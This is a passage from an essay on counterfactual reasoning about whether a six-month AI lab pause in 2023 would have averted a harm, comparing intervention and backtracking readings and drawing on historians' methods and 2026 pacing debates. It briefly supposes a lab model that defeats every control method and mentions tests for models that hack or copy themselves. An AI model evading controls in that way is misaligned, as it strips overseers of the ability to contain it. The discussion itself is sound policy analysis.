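In the actual world there was no alarm, so u is 0. The labs did not pause, legislators passed no rules, and H happened.

To evaluate the running claim by intervention, we set P to 1 and leave everything else alone. The alarm and the rules are still absent, so H still happens, and the claim that a pause would have averted H is false.

To evaluate the claim by backtracking, we keep the equations and ask what could have made P equal 1. Only an alarm could, so u must be 1. The alarm also brings the rules, which prevent H, so the claim is true on this reading.

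Liu and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A stop signal in a factory halts two production lines, A and B. If someone had forced line A to keep running, the signal would still have been on and line B would still have stopped. But if the equipment was working as usual, line A could have kept running only if there was no signal, so line B would have kept running too. They conclude that which answer to give depends on whether we are asking about outside interference or about a different history in which everything works as usual.

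Both answers are calculated correctly, but in the backtracking answer the pause itself isn't what prevents H. If the alarm had happened and the labs had carried on regardless, legislators would still have passed the rules, and H would still not have happened. A campaigner who says "had the labs paused, we would have been spared H" may be right about the imagined history but wrong to conclude that the labs should have paused.

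Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, gives a formula that separates the two contributions. Peña's example is an employee who starts working from home because of a change in circumstances, such as having to care for a relative. Her productivity may change because she works at home, but also because she has a relative to look after. Applied to a pause, the formula is

> H₁′ − H₀ = (H₁′ − H₀′) + (H₀′ − H₀).

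The subscript is 1 if the labs pause and 0 if they do not, and the prime marks the changed circumstances. Peña takes averages, but we don't need them here because everything in the model is certain. The left-hand side is the total difference between the imagined history and the actual one. The first bracket is the effect of pausing under the changed circumstances, and the second is the effect of the changed circumstances without a pause. In the alarm model, the first bracket is 0 and the second is −1, so the alarm accounts for the total difference.

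### Pause model 2: an accident

Backtracking does not always make a pause look better. Suppose that the labs would have paused only after a serious accident, W, and that AI would also have caused serious harm later if they had not paused. Write D for serious harm of either kind:

- W = u
- P = W
- D = 1 if W = 1 or P = 0, and otherwise D = 0

In fact there was no accident and no pause, and serious harm followed in 2026. If we intervene to make the labs pause, there is still no accident, so D is 0 and the pause averts serious harm. If we backtrack, the labs pause because of an accident, so D is 1 and the pause does not avert serious harm.

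The harm in the backtracked history is the accident that frightened the labs, perhaps in 2022, which is a different event from H, the actual harm in 2026. If H happens only when the labs do not pause, then "H would not have happened" is true on both readings. The readings disagree only about "there would have been no serious harm". Someone who switches from the first claim to the second can seem to have refuted a claim about H without having said anything about H.

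| | What actually happened | Intervening on the pause | Backtracking from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model 1 | No alarm, pause or rules; H happens | Pause but no alarm or rules; H happens | Alarm, pause and rules; H does not happen |
| Pause model 2 | No accident or pause; H happens | Pause but no accident; no serious harm | Accident and pause; H does not happen, but the accident is a serious harm |

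With D in place of H, Peña's formula gives 0 for both brackets in the accident model. A pause cannot undo an accident that has already happened, and without a pause there would have been serious harm anyway. But a yes-or-no variable like D is crude. Most people would rather have one disaster than two, and if the accident was much smaller than H, they might prefer the backtracked history. To make that comparison, we would have to replace D with a measure of the amount of harm.

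### Several routes at once

Both models allow only one way for the pause to come about, but in reality there were several, and the antecedent doesn't specify which to imagine. *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* describes this as a general problem for accounts that rely on interventions, and proposes that people prefer the ways of bringing about an antecedent that are more likely given what they know about causes.

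Suppose there were three routes to a six-month pause. The labs' leaders might simply have agreed to it, a new regulation might have required it, or an accident might have prompted it. Suppose also that H would have happened with probability 0.7 after a simple agreement, 0.3 after regulation that stayed in force, and 0.9 after an accident, perhaps because an accident would mean that dangerous systems were already in wide use. The table gives the weights two people might attach to the routes. All the numbers are invented.

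| Route to the pause | Probability of H | First person's weights | Second person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders simply agree | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| New regulation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| An accident first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overall probability of H | | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The person who thinks regulation is the most likely route gets 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.56. The person who thinks an accident is the most likely route gets 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.76. An intervention changes only the leaders' decision and leaves the laws and the safety record as they were, so it gives 0.7 regardless of the weights.

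A backtracker may therefore think better or worse of a pause than someone who intervenes. If R is the weight on regulation and W the weight on an accident, the overall probability of H is

> 0.7 − 0.4R + 0.2W.

This is below 0.7 if the weight on an accident is less than twice the weight on regulation, and above 0.7 if it is more than twice. Even if an accident has no weight, H is less likely than not only if regulation has a weight of more than one half. The two people could agree on every probability in the second column and still argue about H, when their only disagreement is about how a pause would have come about.

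The weights are shares of the histories in which the labs pause, so they don't measure how likely a pause was. If the chances of a pause by these routes in early 2023 had been 2, 5 and 3 in a thousand, the weights would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Even a quite likely accident should get a small weight if the labs would probably have carried on after it. People who picture a dramatic accident may forget to consider whether it would have led to a pause, and so give it too much weight.

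### When the readings agree

The two readings agree when the causes we change to bring about the pause affect the harm only through the pause. Suppose a worried friend's phone call persuades an executive to pause, and the call has no other consequences. H then has the same value whether we imagine the call or set the pause from outside, because everything H depends on is the same in both cases. This condition fails in the alarm model because the alarm also affects H through the rules, and in the accident model because the accident is itself a serious harm.

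De Aguas and Jullum prove a more general version, which needs a further condition when we are unsure about the actual background. How the pause comes about must not provide further evidence about how the harm would respond to it. For example, we may not know how cautious a lab was in 2023. A cautious lab would have been easier to persuade to pause, and might also have used the six months better. If we suppose that a phone call was enough to persuade the lab, we have some reason to think it was cautious, and so that the pause would have done some good. An intervention gives us no such reason, since it would stop a reckless lab just as easily.

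The two readings agree whenever the condition holds, but they can also agree without it. If a pause alone or safety rules alone would have prevented H, then H does not happen on either reading of the alarm model, even though the alarm still affects H by another path.

An intervention can also be one of the histories a backtracker considers. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that this is always so in models where we can recover every background condition exactly from what happened. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' example, changing only u₂ has the same consequences as intervening on Y. For a pause, the equivalent would be a change of mind with no cause outside the executive's head and no effect except the pause.

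Reasons for pausing usually have wider effects than that. Suppose one leading lab unilaterally stops training. If it says only that its safety methods are inadequate, rivals and governments may suspect a mistake or a publicity stunt and carry on. But if it stopped because its newest model had defeated every control method it had, it could show outsiders the results, and other labs could look for the same problem in their own models.

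That evidence would cause the pause and could also persuade rivals directly, so it could affect H by two paths. Governments and rivals would react partly to the reasons for the pause. So even if the question is only how the world would react to a pause, we cannot answer it without deciding what those reasons were and how much of the evidence the lab would publish.

### When backtracking has no answer or too little to say

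We can always intervene on a variable, but backtracking may have no solution. For example, we might ask whether H would have happened if the labs had paused without an alarm. In the alarm model, P equals A, so no background condition produces a pause without an alarm, and backtracking gives no answer. Backtracking can also fail if we allow too few conditions to change. In the three-variable example, if only u₃ may differ, Y stays at 2, so we cannot suppose that it was 3.

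Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest a way round this. They add a switch to each equation, which is normally off. When it is on, it overrides the equation and sets the variable directly, as an intervention would. We can then weigh overriding an equation against supposing a different past, and use the switch when no past, or only a very strange one, would produce the antecedent. This amounts to allowing small miracles with a penalty, and we have to choose how large the penalty is.

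Backtracking also cannot tell a chain of causes from a common cause. Change one equation in the alarm model, so that the pause itself leads to the rules:

- A = u
- P = A
- S = P
- H = 1 − S

Perhaps the labs use the six months to write the rules, and legislators then adopt them. As before, if there is an alarm, the labs pause, the rules follow and H does not happen. If there is no alarm, there is no pause, there are no rules and H happens. Each value of u gives the same outcomes in both versions, so on the backtracking reading, H would not have happened in either version had the labs paused. Intervention gives different answers, because making the labs pause produces the rules and prevents H with the new equation but does neither in the original model.

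Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this holds for any two models that give the same outcomes for every set of background conditions. They note that the philosopher Julian Reiss had observed the same thing about counterfactuals in history. A backtracker may therefore be right that H would not have happened had the labs paused, and still not know whether the pause would have done anything to prevent it. To find out, we would have to ask whether legislators would have passed the rules if the alarm had sounded and the labs had kept training.

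## Which pause is being supposed

Two people can agree on how the pause came about and still give opposite verdicts on H, because "pause" has more than one ordinary meaning. Suppose both imagine that the heads of the leading labs met in March 2023, argued, and voted to pause for six months from 1 April. One may imagine that the labs then put off their next big training runs, and the other that they stopped all work on making AI more capable.

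People who argue about real policies have the same trouble. After taking part in a 2023 debate described in *Pause For Thought*, David Manheim was surprised at how many opponents had attacked something other than what supporters proposed. By late 2026 people were talking about "pacing" AI, or choosing how fast it develops. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what that meant either, so opponents accused supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters promised benefits that would never appear.

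### What has to be specified

The running claim leaves several questions open, and the answer to any of them could change the verdict on H:

- Which labs stop? The leading labs might be three American companies or a dozen around the world. The author of *We're not ready* would have had the whole world pause at once, but was less sure that a partial pause would be good.
- What do they stop? Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, allows for two versions. In one, a lab stops only its frontier training runs (those for its most capable models), and in the other it also stops small-scale research on capabilities. A lab could also keep training and merely hold back its new models. That would help if H came from the public's use of a model, but not if it came from a model at work inside the lab.
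- Is the pause conditional? Irving favours pauses that end if other companies do not follow. A lab that paused on those terms in April 2023 might have been training again by June.
- Do chip makers carry on as before?
- How does the pause end, and what do people expect in the meantime?

*Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) answers the last question for an imagined two-year pause from 2028, which restricts large data centres and cuts the pace of AI progress to a fifth of what it would have been. In its scenario, people in 2028 expect development to resume in some form in 2030 but have little confidence that governments will allow full speed. Such expectations affect what investors fund during the pause, so two pauses that end on the same day can leave the industry in different states.

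A contributor to *Is pausing AI possible* thought it misleading to call any available policy a pause, and guessed that even a strictly enforced limit on computing power would slow AI by a factor of only two to four, because developers would spread their training over many sites and use their chips more efficiently. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks what somebody would have to verify under each pacing proposal. If nobody checks, we also have to decide whether the labs in the imagined history keep their word.

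### The versions debated in 2023

In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions in the 2023 debate into five groups, four of which are versions of a pause.

| Version | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | AI companies agree to a request to stop | After six months, or some other fixed time |
| Surgical pause | Leading labs stop just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before less careful rivals catch up |
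| Regulatory pause | Governments hold back frontier models | When a regulator is ready to vet them |
| Total stop | Governments ban frontier development and enforce the ban | Perhaps after a few decades, when enforcement fails |

The fifth position was that there should be no pause.

The pause in the running claim sounds most like a simple pause, which is what the 2023 letter requested. According to Alexander, the organisers of the debate could not find anyone to defend it. Most participants thought the companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If they were right about every lab, the labs could have kept to a six-month pause on such runs without changing their plans. If the antecedent means only a pause on those runs, it may have been true, in which case the imagined 2026 is the actual one and H happens.

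Supporters of a surgical pause think timing matters most, because researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have more advanced systems to study. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the right length for a pause is just under two years. *AI pause* replies that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right second, and that pausing once would make a second pause more likely. If so, a six-month pause in 2023 might have done little directly but still averted H by making it easier to pause again in 2025.

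By definition, a regulatory pause ends with a regulator in place. Manheim suggested an agency that would approve small systems with little scrutiny but test frontier models for signs of danger, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. If H came from a model that would have failed such a test, the regulatory pause would have averted it, and the simple pause probably would not have. But setting up an agency could easily take longer than six months, and a pause that long is not the one in the running claim.

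### Compute overhang

Alexander also objects that a simple pause would create a compute overhang, meaning computing power that labs could have used for training but have not. The argument has six steps:

1. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips become faster and cheaper.
2. A pause slows the search for better methods only slightly, by leaving researchers with fewer big models to test them on.
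3. It does not slow the improvement of chips at all.
4. When the pause ends, every company rushes to train models that take advantage of the better chips.
5. AI therefore makes in one jump the progress that it would otherwise have made gradually.
6. The jump is more dangerous, because developers have had no chance to find and fix problems in the systems in between.

Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause, relies heavily on the last step. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden advances, and considers even moderately sudden ones much riskier than gradual ones.

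To estimate the jump in October 2023, suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and that labs double their training budgets every year. These numbers are invented but plausible. Over six months, better chips multiply the size of the largest affordable training run by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, and bigger budgets multiply it by 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. Together they make it about 1.68 times as large. Better chips alone would make it only 19 per cent larger, so most of the jump depends on budgets continuing to grow while the labs have nothing big to train, an assumption that the six steps leave out.

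The overhang argument is also hard to reconcile with the objection that labs would not have started a big run within six months anyway. If that is true of a lab, the pause removes no intermediate models, and the lab starts the same run in October that it would have started without the pause. A critic therefore cannot claim, about the same lab, both that the pause would have changed nothing and that it would have caused a dangerous jump.

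Other replies depend on the version of the pause. The third step may be weaker if governments restrict chips as well as training, or if labs order fewer chips while they are not training. The fourth step fails if a regulator lets companies scale up a little at a time, though Belrose expects that countries outside the pause would start to catch up, which would make a gradual return politically difficult. Someone who accepts every step may still think the jump worth risking if researchers would have learned enough in the six months, though Amodei has doubts about what they could have learned from the models of 2023.

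### The worry that investment would not restart

In late 2026 some people had the opposite fear. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only steadily improving chips and growing investment drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. Momentum will be hard to recover once lost, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of scarce money and slow progress.

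Three weeks earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace had written that the risk of not starting again for an extremely long time was low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Grace's point is a good reply to the fear that AI would be lost forever, but a weaker one to the fear of a five-year AI winter, and five years from 2023 would have been long enough to matter for H. In the example above, if training budgets had halved during the pause and stayed there, the first big run in October 2023 would have been about 0.6 times the size of April's, with no jump. The systems that caused H might then not have existed by 2026. wolajacy would regard that history as a disaster, since the essay's main claim is that never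 developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But the running claim is only about H, and it may well be true if investment would have fallen in this way.

Both fears depend on what investors do during the pause, so they cannot both come true in the same pause. wolajacy was also writing about 2026, when investment was enormous. Much less money was invested in early 2023, and it is hard to say whether the boom would have been easier to stop or to restart at that earlier stage.

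Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that the pause itself might never end, like the supposedly temporary moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests. The running claim rules out an endless pause by specifying "for six months", but it still allows for a lasting loss of investment.

### Anthropic's delay in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*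 (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Lotz (2026) called this a delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, while StanislavKrym (2026) called it a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei evidently did not count it as the kind of pause that his essay calls undesirable. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computers on to the next stage of training anyway. Another doubted that Amodei would give up people's trust for so small a gain. So even when a delay actually happened, we need a counterfactual to say what it changed.

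Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, Lifland gave a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The two figures are compatible because Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of AI research. The forecasters compare when given capabilities arrive with and without a restriction, and report the median difference across a wide range of possible futures. For Anthropic's delay, they assumed that the company's other research and development would continue. Lifland thought the model somewhat underestimated the effect. The model takes the growth of computing power as given. ronbodkin (2026) adapted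 it in *AI Takeoff*, assuming that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year regardless of AI progress, and considered this reasonable for about two years unless the market crashed.

Two or three days is only 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. Other estimates from this model or the same group suggest that what a lab stops can matter more than how long it stops.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
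|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| Each new model waits 14 days before it helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automatic, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Each new model waits 60 days | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
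| Research on capabilities gets at most 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that waiting periods do so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Something similar probably applies when a pretraining run is delayed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed advances made outside pretraining as a difficulty for his own proposal to limit pretraining. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap that restricts the research itself, and their rough estimate of its effect is more than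 a hundred times as large as Lifland's for the pretraining delay.

It would be a mistake to multiply Lifland's figure by a little over four, the ratio of six months to six weeks, and conclude that a pause from April 2023 would have postponed dangerous AI by 9 to 13 days. Anthropic delayed one run while its rivals carried on, whereas in the running claim the leading labs stop together, so none of them can keep advancing the frontier. They may also stop much more than pretraining. Finally, the estimate is for a time when AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. They did not in 2023, so six months without new models would have affected the pace of research differently.

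A fixed projection of growth in computing power may be good enough for a six-week delay by one company. For a joint pause of six months, the arguments about overhang and restarting dispute whether investors and chip makers would have carried on regardless, so a model that assumes an answer cannot settle the question.

Even with a correct figure for 2023, we would not know whether the pause averts H. A near-copy of H two weeks later still counts as H, so a short delay would not avert H by itself. But a pause that delayed nothing would avert H if the labs used it to write a safety test that caught the fault.

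### "Would" and "might"

Suppose an event H would have happened if the labs had postponed only their large training runs, but not if they had stopped all capabilities research. The claim that H would not have happened had the labs paused does not specify which kind of pause is meant.

On Lewis's theory, a "would" claim needs all the closest worlds to agree. If the closest worlds include pauses of both kinds, neither this claim nor the claim that H would have happened anyway is true, just as when H depends partly on chance. We can say only that H might have happened and might not. Lewis defined "might" in terms of "would":

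"If A had been the case, C might have been the case" is true if and only if "If A had been the case, C would not have been the case" is false.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who published a possible-worlds theory of conditionals in 1968, treats a counterfactual as a claim about a single selected world. When nothing settles which of several worlds to select, the counterfactual is true if it holds whichever one we select, false if it fails whichever one we select, and otherwise indeterminate.

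The standard example, from W. V. Quine, is whether the French composer Bizet would have been Italian if he and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. They could have both been Italian or both been French, and neither possibility seems closer to the facts. For Lewis it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. For Stalnaker both claims are indeterminate, but it is true that one or the other holds. Lewis admitted that his position sounds like a contradiction at first, but thought that avoiding it would require giving up too much elsewhere.

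On Lewis's theory, a sceptic can show that a claim about a pause is false by showing that just one of the closest worlds contains H, though it does not follow that the pause would have made no difference. On Stalnaker's theory, the sceptic ought to ask which pause the speaker means, which seems closer to what people do when someone has left out a detail. Stalnaker's theory also makes sense of partial confidence. Someone who gives most of the weight to versions of the pause without H can be fairly confident in the claim, even though it is false on Lewis's theory. But neither theory allows the speaker to assert the claim outright.

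Lewis's ranking might settle which pause is being supposed. Persuading several labs to stop all their research would probably have taken longer than persuading them to postpone a few training runs. Without simultaneous miracles, the imagined history would therefore have to diverge from ours earlier, which makes a world less close. The closest worlds with a pause will thus tend to be those with the weakest pause that fits the speaker's words, so anyone who thinks that only a strong pause would have averted H has to specify a strong pause in the antecedent.

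### Well-defined interventions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with body weight. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman (2008) ask what it means to say that someone would have lived longer had she weighed less. She might have weighed less because she exercised, ate less, or smoked, and these could affect her lifespan quite differently even if they led to the same weight. A trial that assigns people to exercise or to a diet can measure a well-defined effect, but it is the effect of the exercise or the diet rather than of weight as such.

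Hernán and Taubman argue that studies which only compare the death rates of heavier and lighter people violate a condition called consistency. Consistency requires, roughly, that the outcome we observe in people of a certain weight be the outcome they would have had if we had given them that weight. If different ways of changing weight lead to different outcomes, there is no single outcome for the observed one to match.

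Pearl replied in 2018 that the effect of weight is well defined within a causal model, regardless of how people might change their weight. The side effects of smoking or exercise are separate paths in the model, and we can leave them out when we ask what weight does.

This is a reasonable answer about routes, but it helps less with versions. Two women who each weigh 70 kilograms have the same weight, however they reached it, whereas two labs that have each "paused" may have done very different things. In the pause models of the previous section, P is 1 both for a lab that postpones one training run and for a lab that sends all its researchers home. An equation that links P to H could be right about one lab and wrong about the other.

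We do not have to specify every detail. It is enough to continue until the versions that remain all give the same verdict on H. If H depended on how much research the labs did in 2023, for instance, the running claim might become:

> If, from 1 April to 30 September 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped all training runs larger than GPT-4's and all smaller experiments meant to make models more capable, with no restrictions on chip makers and no conditions on resuming, harm H would not have happened.

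A critic who rejects that claim has to argue about what those three companies would have done in October.

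## Whether the pause must have been historically possible

A critic may refuse to discuss the claim, even when it specifies the companies, dates and kinds of work, arguing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would never have paused. Historians have long disagreed about this sort of objection. Many take an imagined change to the past seriously only if it could really have happened, so they ask how it would have come about, which leads them to backtrack. Others think that asking this changes the subject.

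### The minimal rewrite rule

The usual standard is the minimal rewrite rule, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out in 1996. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, divides it into two requirements. The imagined change must be plausible given what we know of the period, and so must each step from the change to its supposed result. Tetlock and Belkin illustrate the second requirement with the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet Union had not put missiles there in 1962. They reject it because American leaders did not intend to invade and thought the losses would be too great.

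The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 easily meets the first requirement. Lebow (2000) recounts in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that an accomplice had already missed the archduke, and Gavrilo Princip was lamenting the failure when the archduke's car stopped in front of him because the cars ahead had taken a wrong turn. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, Franz Ferdinand could easily have gone home alive. A Cold War without nuclear weapons is quite different, because the century's science and politics would have had to develop differently.

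Lebow distinguishes plausible-world counterfactuals from miracle counterfactuals. Levy (2015) explains in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that a miracle counterfactual lets us change anything without explaining how the other world arose from ours. Lewis uses "miracle" differently. If a few extra neurons fired in a driver's brain and he therefore got home safely, Lewis would call the firing a small miracle, but a historian would call the safe drive home a plausible-world change.

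Zhao points out in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* that the rule is vague because it does not specify which facts ought to change least. The historian Niall Ferguson proposed limiting counterfactuals to alternatives that people considered at the time. A six-month pause passes this test, since the open letter asked for one. But the test is a poor guide to what could have happened. It can be too strict, since, as Virmajoki observes, few people in the late nineteenth century thought a fundamental change in physics plausible, and one soon followed. It may also be too generous, since it admits the pause although even Tegmark did not expect the labs to comply.

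### A different prime minister in 1938

*Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (Reiss 2009) examines how scholars apply the rule in practice. One of its cases comes from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who asked what would have happened if Britain had stood up to Hitler over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia that he demanded in 1938. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain agreed at Munich to let Hitler take it, and war followed a year later anyway.

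Khong goes further back than Chamberlain's decision to appease Hitler and asks who else might have been prime minister. Too much else would have had to be different for Chamberlain himself to take a firm line, because he was too sure that appeasement was right and the hawks in his cabinet no longer had a say. Khong finds three candidates, Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill, who all wanted to confront Germany and were prominent enough that one of them could have had the job. Hitler knew that Britain would behave very differently under any of them.

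Khong then considers three ways confrontation might have turned out. Hitler might have backed down. He seemed to do so when the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, threatened to leave the talks if Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, and Hitler denied wanting to annex any Czechs. German officers who thought their country unready for war might have overthrown him. Or war might have begun in 1938, with Czechoslovakia intact and on the Allied side. Khong concludes that confrontation would have been the better policy, because even its worst outcome would have been no worse than what happened in 1939.

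On Lewis's standard reading, we would change a few neurons in Chamberlain's brain shortly before Munich and keep everything else the same. Hitler would then have faced a man he had reason to think was bluffing, leading the same divided government. Hitler might have reacted quite differently to Churchill, so whether we conclude that firmness would have worked could depend on which reading we choose.

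### Kennedy's resolve before the missile crisis

In another of Reiss's cases, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein refuse to consider the antecedent. After the Cuban missile crisis, many people held that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent missiles if President Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. Lebow and Stein asked what could have led Kennedy to do so. Before the Soviet build-up of conventional arms in Cuba, he had no reason to suspect that missiles would follow, and with elections still months away, he had no domestic reason to issue a warning. To give him a reason, we would have to move the elections or change what he could have known, and Reiss explains that this would rewrite too much history.

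Ruling out an antecedent does not show that the conditional is false, but Lebow has separate evidence that it is. Material that came to light in the Gorbachev years suggests that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He feared that Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba and would use the navy to stop any ships carrying missiles to deter the invasion. If so, a tougher Kennedy might have made Khrushchev more anxious to send them. This argument is about the effects of greater resolve, so we can use it even if Kennedy might have shown more.

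Lebow and Stein also considered an American attack on the missile sites. They thought Khrushchev might have reacted differently to an air strike that killed several hundred Soviet soldiers than to an invasion that killed or wounded tens of thousands and toppled Fidel Castro. His reaction would also have depended on America's allies and on pressure within the Soviet leadership, so they concluded that nobody can know what he would have done. "Had the United States attacked" therefore leaves out details that could change the outcome, as does "had the labs paused".

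### When a historian may assert a counterfactual

Reiss turned this practice into a definition. Take a historian with certain beliefs about the evidence and about what generally causes what. Relative to those beliefs, the historian may assert "If X had not happened, Y would not have happened" if and only if:

1. X and Y both happened.
2. The absence of X is historically consistent, and precise enough to allow a judgment about Y.
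3. The historian judges that Y would not have happened in those circumstances.

Reiss counts an antecedent as historically consistent if conditions at the time made it likely, though it did not happen. "Likely" seems too strong, even for Reiss's own examples. Khong showed only that Britain could well have had a hawkish prime minister in 1938, not that it probably would have. The condition is more reasonable if it requires only that the antecedent had a real chance of happening.

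The definition is about when we may assert a conditional, whereas Lewis was trying to say when one is true. Two historians with different evidence can therefore be entitled to assert opposite conditionals. In the running claim, X is the labs' decision to carry on and Y is H, so the first condition holds by assumption. The second condition requires us to specify the pause in enough detail and show that it had a real chance of happening.

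Reiss reports that virtually every historical counterfactual he has examined backtracks. This is harmless if the historian only starts the story earlier, but it causes trouble when the earlier change affects the outcome by a second path. Chamberlain argued that Britain was not well enough armed to fight Germany, but he was partly responsible for the slow pace of rearmament. If Churchill had been prime minister, Britain would probably have had stronger forces, and these could have affected the war whatever Churchill said about the Sudetenland. Khong's conditional could then be true even if firmness at Munich would have achieved nothing by itself. The alarm in pause model 1 creates the same problem because it leads to both the pause and the safety rules.

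A historian who followed Khong's method for 2023 would look for people who favoured a pause and could have been running the leading labs by that spring. But someone cautious enough to stop training in April would probably have spent more on safety in 2022 and released models more slowly in 2024. If H does not happen under such a person, we cannot tell whether the six-month pause or the person's other decisions prevented it. The problem is worse in an example from Lebow. Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election, would probably have preferred an air strike on the Cuban missiles to Kennedy's blockade. But Nixon might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

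Reiss accepts the objection but does not think it is a reason to reject the method. Historians and policymakers often want to know what made a difference. Suppose that Britain could have confronted Germany only by rearming first, and that the arms would have deterred Hitler while the diplomacy did nothing. On Reiss's view, it doesn't matter to a government choosing a policy which of the two deterred him, because it gets both together.

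That is convincing as long as the two come together. If the only way to get a pause had been a law that also set up permanent inspections, a legislator would not need to know whether the pause or the inspections prevent H. But labs can also stop without a law, as Anthropic did with one training run in 2026. A campaigner who persuaded them to do so would be wrong to expect the benefits of the law as well.

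In *Backtracking Analysis and Causal Ascription of Singular Historicals*, Hou (2020) finds difference-making an unsatisfactory substitute for causation and proposes an analysis that backtracks but also uses interventions, so that historians can still identify causes. One constraint on the analysis is that counterfactuals are not transitive. In pause model 2, for instance, an accident would have led to a pause, and a pause would have averted serious harm, but the accident would not have averted it. A historian can easily overlook this when combining a believable route to a pause with a separate argument about its benefits.

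### Keeping to the original question

Virmajoki thinks that historians worry too much about how an imagined change would have come about. Suppose we ask whether E would have happened if C had happened. A historian who follows the minimal rewrite rule looks for D, the most plausible situation in which C happens, and works out whether D leads to E. But that answers a question about D. For example, if we ask about British firmness, a conclusion about Churchill as prime minister may be correct but doesn't answer our question.

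Virmajoki's remedy is to stipulate that an intervention brings about C and changes nothing else that matters to E. His main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when the astronomer Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the sun and confirmed Einstein's prediction of how much gravity bends light. To ask what would have happened without the observation, we can suppose that clouds hid the stars. We need not suppose that Eddington lacked the Quaker faith that made him eager to reunite British and German scientists after the war, because without it he might have acted differently in many other ways.

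We also shouldn't judge an intervention by how likely it is. If the reading falls on a barometer in an abandoned house, the cause is much more likely to be the weather than someone pushing the needle. But to know whether the reading influences storms, we have to imagine someone pushing the needle. Virmajoki quotes the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who says that if we want to know what difference an event made, its plausibility "doesn't really matter".

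As Virmajoki grants, people sometimes say one thing when they mean another. Someone who says "had the labs paused" may be thinking of a world with a powerful AI regulator. That person should ask about the regulator instead, by stipulating an intervention that creates one.

It is harder to find a cause for the labs' pause that is as convenient as the clouds. A long power cut would stop their machines, but their researchers could go on planning the next models, and no rival or government would see it as a sign of restraint. If we stipulate an intervention, we can leave out the accident or new law that might have caused the pause, but we still have to suppose that the labs gave some explanation for stopping.

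### Fogel's railways

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel built a mathematical model of the American economy and calculated that output in 1890 would have been only slightly lower without railways. The philosopher Jon Elster held that a counterfactual antecedent "must be capable of insertion into the real past", and thought Fogel's was not. As Zhao summarises the objection, what we know of technological change implies that Americans without railways would have developed something else that did the same job.

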